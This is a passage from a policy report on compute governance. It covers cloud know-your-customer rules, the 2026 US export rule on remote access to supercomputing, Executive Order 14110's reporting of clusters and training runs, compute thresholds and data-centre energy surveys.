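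Commerce published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. According to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), it would have required cloud companies and their resellers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify their beneficial owners. For a large training run, they would also have had to report the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. Commerce could then have ordered a company to close an account. Egan and Heim had proposed full checks on any customer above a threshold, whereas the Commerce proposal would have required identity checks on foreign customers of every size and on no American ones.

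Allison and Triolo doubt that cloud companies could verify much of this. A provider can see heavy use of its machines, but it would have to ask the customer about safety testing or past security breaches, and the answers might not be enough for officials to judge the risk. Both presidents' orders relied on a 1970s emergency-powers law that also supports American sanctions, and Allison and Triolo warn that a court challenge to the law's overuse could damage the sanctions too.

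Their other main concern is how allies would react. Three American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure, and the rule would let Washington order them to drop a foreign customer. French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the plan could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo would prefer developers to report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had notified its government. This approach addresses allies' concerns about sovereignty better than Egan and Heim's plan to start with an American scheme and seek partners afterwards, but it would take much longer to negotiate.

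Allison and Triolo expected the rule to survive these complaints, and Commerce hoped to finish it by the end of 2024. In March 2025 it was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, but his own 2021 order still supported the identity checks.

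Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition of selling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. In exchange, the Bureau requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. The applicant must also list remote users that are based in, or have a parent company based in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The government therefore gets a partial list of customers, but only for chips sold under these licences.

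The interim final rule of November 2026 goes further. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as narrowing BIS's position, held since 2009, that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

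"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,840, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. At 30 per cent utilisation, those chips would take nearly three years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore applies to much smaller amounts of computing power than Egan and Heim had in mind. It also measures capacity, not accumulated use, so officials don't have to wait for a total to build up.

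BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder to split an order. A customer could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites.

To comply, exporters and data-centre operators must find out who owns their large customers, so the rule amounts to a KYC duty for part of the market. It does not give the government a general view of who is training the most capable models, which was the other purpose of Egan and Heim's scheme. It also restricts customers by country, which Egan and Heim had advised against, though it requires licences instead of imposing a complete ban. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. A Chinese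 company that rents chips inside the United States may therefore fall outside it.

Congress has considered a broader power in the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*), and in August it was still before the Senate Banking Committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that an earlier version covered remote access only where the Commerce Secretary found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, so it might have left out many ordinary cloud services.

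A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced it on 26 June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies the legal clarity they need to come forward. The banks' record before 1985 suggests that many companies would not report misuse voluntarily.

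## Reporting large clusters and training runs to governments

A register of large clusters would include companies that train models on their own machines, which customer checks would miss. In Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (June 2023), Heim said he wanted "a registry of everybody who has more than 5,000 chips", and to know who was using large numbers of them and maybe for what. 5,000 chips then cost between $50 million and $200 million, so the register would have left out almost every business and university. Heim thought fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering even 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

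Heim suggested starting with a voluntary register, since some leading developers had shown interest, and perhaps enforcing it later through cloud companies. But he called enforcement an open question, because customers expect cloud companies not to see their work. Netflix, for example, runs on Amazon's machines even though Amazon has a competing video service. Still, he thought the billing record of chips and hours "already gets you a long way". A developer could also avoid the register by training its model abroad. To prevent this, Heim proposed exporting chips only to countries that would enforce the same rules, so the register would depend on effective export controls.

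In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that cloud providers record how much compute their customers use, mostly from data they already collect for billing, and pass the records to a government where the law requires it. Officials could use the records to study how compute is distributed across the country, look for unreported training runs, or trace a harmful model to whoever trained it.

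Heim and colleagues agree with Egan and Heim that providers could probably distinguish training from inference by how the hardware runs. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

*Governing Through the Cloud* also treats a company that supplies compute to its own AI developers, such as Meta, as a provider, so that companies can't avoid the rules by calling the use internal. One of the paper's reasons for involving providers is that developers' own reports may be unreliable. That reason doesn't apply to a company like this, which would be keeping records on itself.

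### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly required such reports. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect them from owners of large clusters and developers of the most powerful models.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a large cluster meant machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers also had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These reports covered their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and safety test results.

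On 26 January 2024 Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developers. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would email Commerce every quarter about any reportable activity, including anything planned for the next six months. Commerce would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year altogether.

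The timetable left a small gap, because a company could plan and finish a training run between notices. Suppose a company decided on 20 April, just after the deadline for the spring notice, to train a model on a cluster at the threshold. A 39-day run starting on 1 May would end on 9 June, but the next notice would not be due until 15 July. This would probably be rare, because companies plan runs of this size well in advance.

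### What the thresholds would cover

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100 chips, running at their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. The table shows how long a training run would take on clusters of different sizes if their chips achieved 30 per cent of their rated speed.

| H100 chips | Origin of the figure | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
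| 760 | Export rule of November 2026 | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| 5,000 | Heim's registry | 78 days | 2.1 years |
| 101,000 | Cluster threshold in the 2023 order | 4 days | 39 days |
| 200,000 | Size of Colossus in March 2025 | 2 days | 19 days |

A cluster of 50,000 chips, half the size at which the order required reporting, could finish a reportable training run in 78 days. The developer would have had to report the run even though the owner did not have to report the cluster. Heim's lower limit would have put clusters on the register long before they were large enough to train such a model in a reasonable time.

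These figures depend on the numerical precision used, because chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the order did not specify the precision. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold if 8-bit operations were counted. The 2024 proposal excluded "sparsity", a method of skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed, but it still didn't specify the precision.

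The proposal also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. A company with 60,000 chips in each of two data centres had no cluster to report under the order, but the proposal would count the two sites as one cluster if links of more than 300 gigabits per second joined them. Developers who learned to train over slower links could still stay below the threshold.

### Legal objections and the security of the data

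The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Critics objected that Congress had not intended the law for continuing supervision of commercial software. The Commerce Department argued that arms makers already use AI, that unreliable models could cause accidents in military use, and that the government had to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare for enemies who might exploit them.

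This case is strongest for a count of companies and clusters, which resembles the industrial surveys that Commerce already runs under the Act. It is weaker for safety-test results, because collecting them looks more like regulating a product. The proposal also let Commerce ask for any "other information" on a model's safety or on national security risks, so a company could not know in advance how much it would have to disclose.

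Commerce called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Companies would have reported what they were about to train and how they protected the weights, so a spy who obtained the reports would know which developers to target and what defences to expect. The Act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but this does not prevent theft. Collecting less would reduce the danger, since a site's address and chip count are much less useful to a thief than a description of its security.

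### After the order

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement to report clusters and training runs. Commerce had not yet finalized the rule, and no court had ruled on the use of the Act. A later president could require the reports again, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act's powers to collect information.

Bills in Congress have since focused on models. In autumn 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing for developers whose systems cross a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The law firm King & Spalding describes a later bill that would create a public registry of frontier models and require companies to join it before selling one. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 also uses the 10²⁶-operation figure, but it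 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, not to report each training run.

The European Union's AI Act does require developers to report some models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a company with Heim's 5,000 chips could cross it in 78 days. The Act does not similarly require companies to report clusters.

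### How well training compute predicts risk

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of training compute as an "initial filter" for choosing which models regulators should examine. Compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities and an even rougher one to the harm it could do. Models have become worse at some tasks as they grew, and the harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society is prepared. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to base most precautions on tests of the model rather than on its compute.

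Compute governance researchers still prefer compute as the starting point because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. Capability tests need an existing model, and nobody can count a model's users before its release. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small companies from reporting.

Regulators would have to review the reporting threshold regularly, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. Estimates of the cost of reaching it vary widely. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million, using a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they consider optimistic. At the same price and 30 per cent utilisation, the cost would be about $168 million, roughly a third of the $520 million that follows from the figures Sastry and colleagues used. Regulators who want to exempt companies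 below a certain size would need a better estimate.

Registers of large clusters are less useful for specialised models. A cluster of 64 H100s could reach the order's lower threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, in about two months. No proposed register would include a cluster that small, so officials would have to rely on the developer to report the run, or on a cloud company if the developer had rented the chips.

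Wiblin's main concern in the interview was that better algorithms might let people train dangerous models on home computers within a decade or two, and that tracking all that hardware would be impractical and invasive. Heim agreed that governing compute would only delay the problem. But he expected large developers to stay ahead, because they can combine the same algorithms with far more compute. If so, the most capable models would still come from the largest clusters, and the owners of those clusters could use them to defend against weaker models.

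The evidence since then supports part of this reply. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Judging by the model's size and training data, the run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed close to the leading American models of the time. Heim's register would not have included a cluster that small either, unless its owner had others. Developers with more compute did move ahead again, as Heim expected, but others could still approach the frontier while staying well below a fixed threshold.

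OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a more direct counterexample. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5, because the company had focused more on the later stages of training. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only the compute used for pre-training, the first and largest stage, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. In July 2025, however, xAI presented its Grok 4 model as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers, as for pre-training. Counting only pre-training would miss about half of that total. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act suggests counting all the compute used to improve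 a model before its release, which suits models like Grok 4 better.

Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes this extra inference, fine-tuning and the reuse of older models as possible ways around training compute thresholds. The paper still defends the thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models.

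The growth of inference makes training-run reports less informative about what AI systems can do. It affects cluster reports less because, as Heim and Koessler note, a cluster threshold applies to possession of the hardware, which the owner can use for either training or inference. Cluster reports therefore still show how much computing power their owners have. But a large cluster becomes weaker evidence that its owner is training a new model, since the chips may be answering users' questions instead.

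### What is visible without compulsory reports

Some of this information is already public. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. But the 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* made up only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025. Compulsory reports would add the sites that owners do not advertise, more exact chip counts and, under the American proposal, plans for the next six months. They would add less about the locations of the very largest American sites, so secrecy is a fairly weak objection to reporting those addresses.

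Any register would also have to keep up with construction. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If one company's clusters grew at that rate, an annual report would show only 30 per cent of its capacity by the time the next one was due, while a quarterly report would show about 74 per cent.

American officials are starting to survey data centres because of the electricity they use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, began voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 after identifying 196 companies with data centres in three regions. According to EIA (2026), the questions covered electricity use, site characteristics and servers. On 27 November the agency proposed an annual national survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center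 Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year and will take comments until 26 January 2027.

One megawatt can power about 780 H100s, since each unit of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts. The survey would therefore cover much smaller clusters than Heim's register, whose threshold of 5,000 chips equals about 6.4 megawatts. But it would also cover ordinary data centres, and because the notice does not list the questions, it is unclear whether owners would have to say which chips they have. The EIA would publish only totals, under a law that restricts such answers to statistical use. A safety regulator could learn how fast the industry was growing, but could not look up a particular company.

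The notice doesn't say whether companies would have to respond. In an earlier letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA said it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots. A letter published by Warren's office argues that a 1974 law already gives the agency explicit authority to demand data from major energy users. That is a more direct legal basis than Biden's order had for asking about safety tests.

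Grid operators want registries that name each large power user because they have to plan for each one. In July 2026 PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, proposed a registry of large users whose power it could cut during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to register users of 50 megawatts or more, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Fifty megawatts can power about 39,000 H100s, so such a registry would include any cluster that met the 2023 order's threshold with those chips, as well as many smaller clusters.

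A bill from Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia would make much of this public. According to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026), it would require the EIA to publish information on existing and proposed data centres, and operators to disclose who owns them and how much energy and water they use. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Officials could use this list to start Heim's register, but they would still have to ask owners how many AI chips each data centre held.
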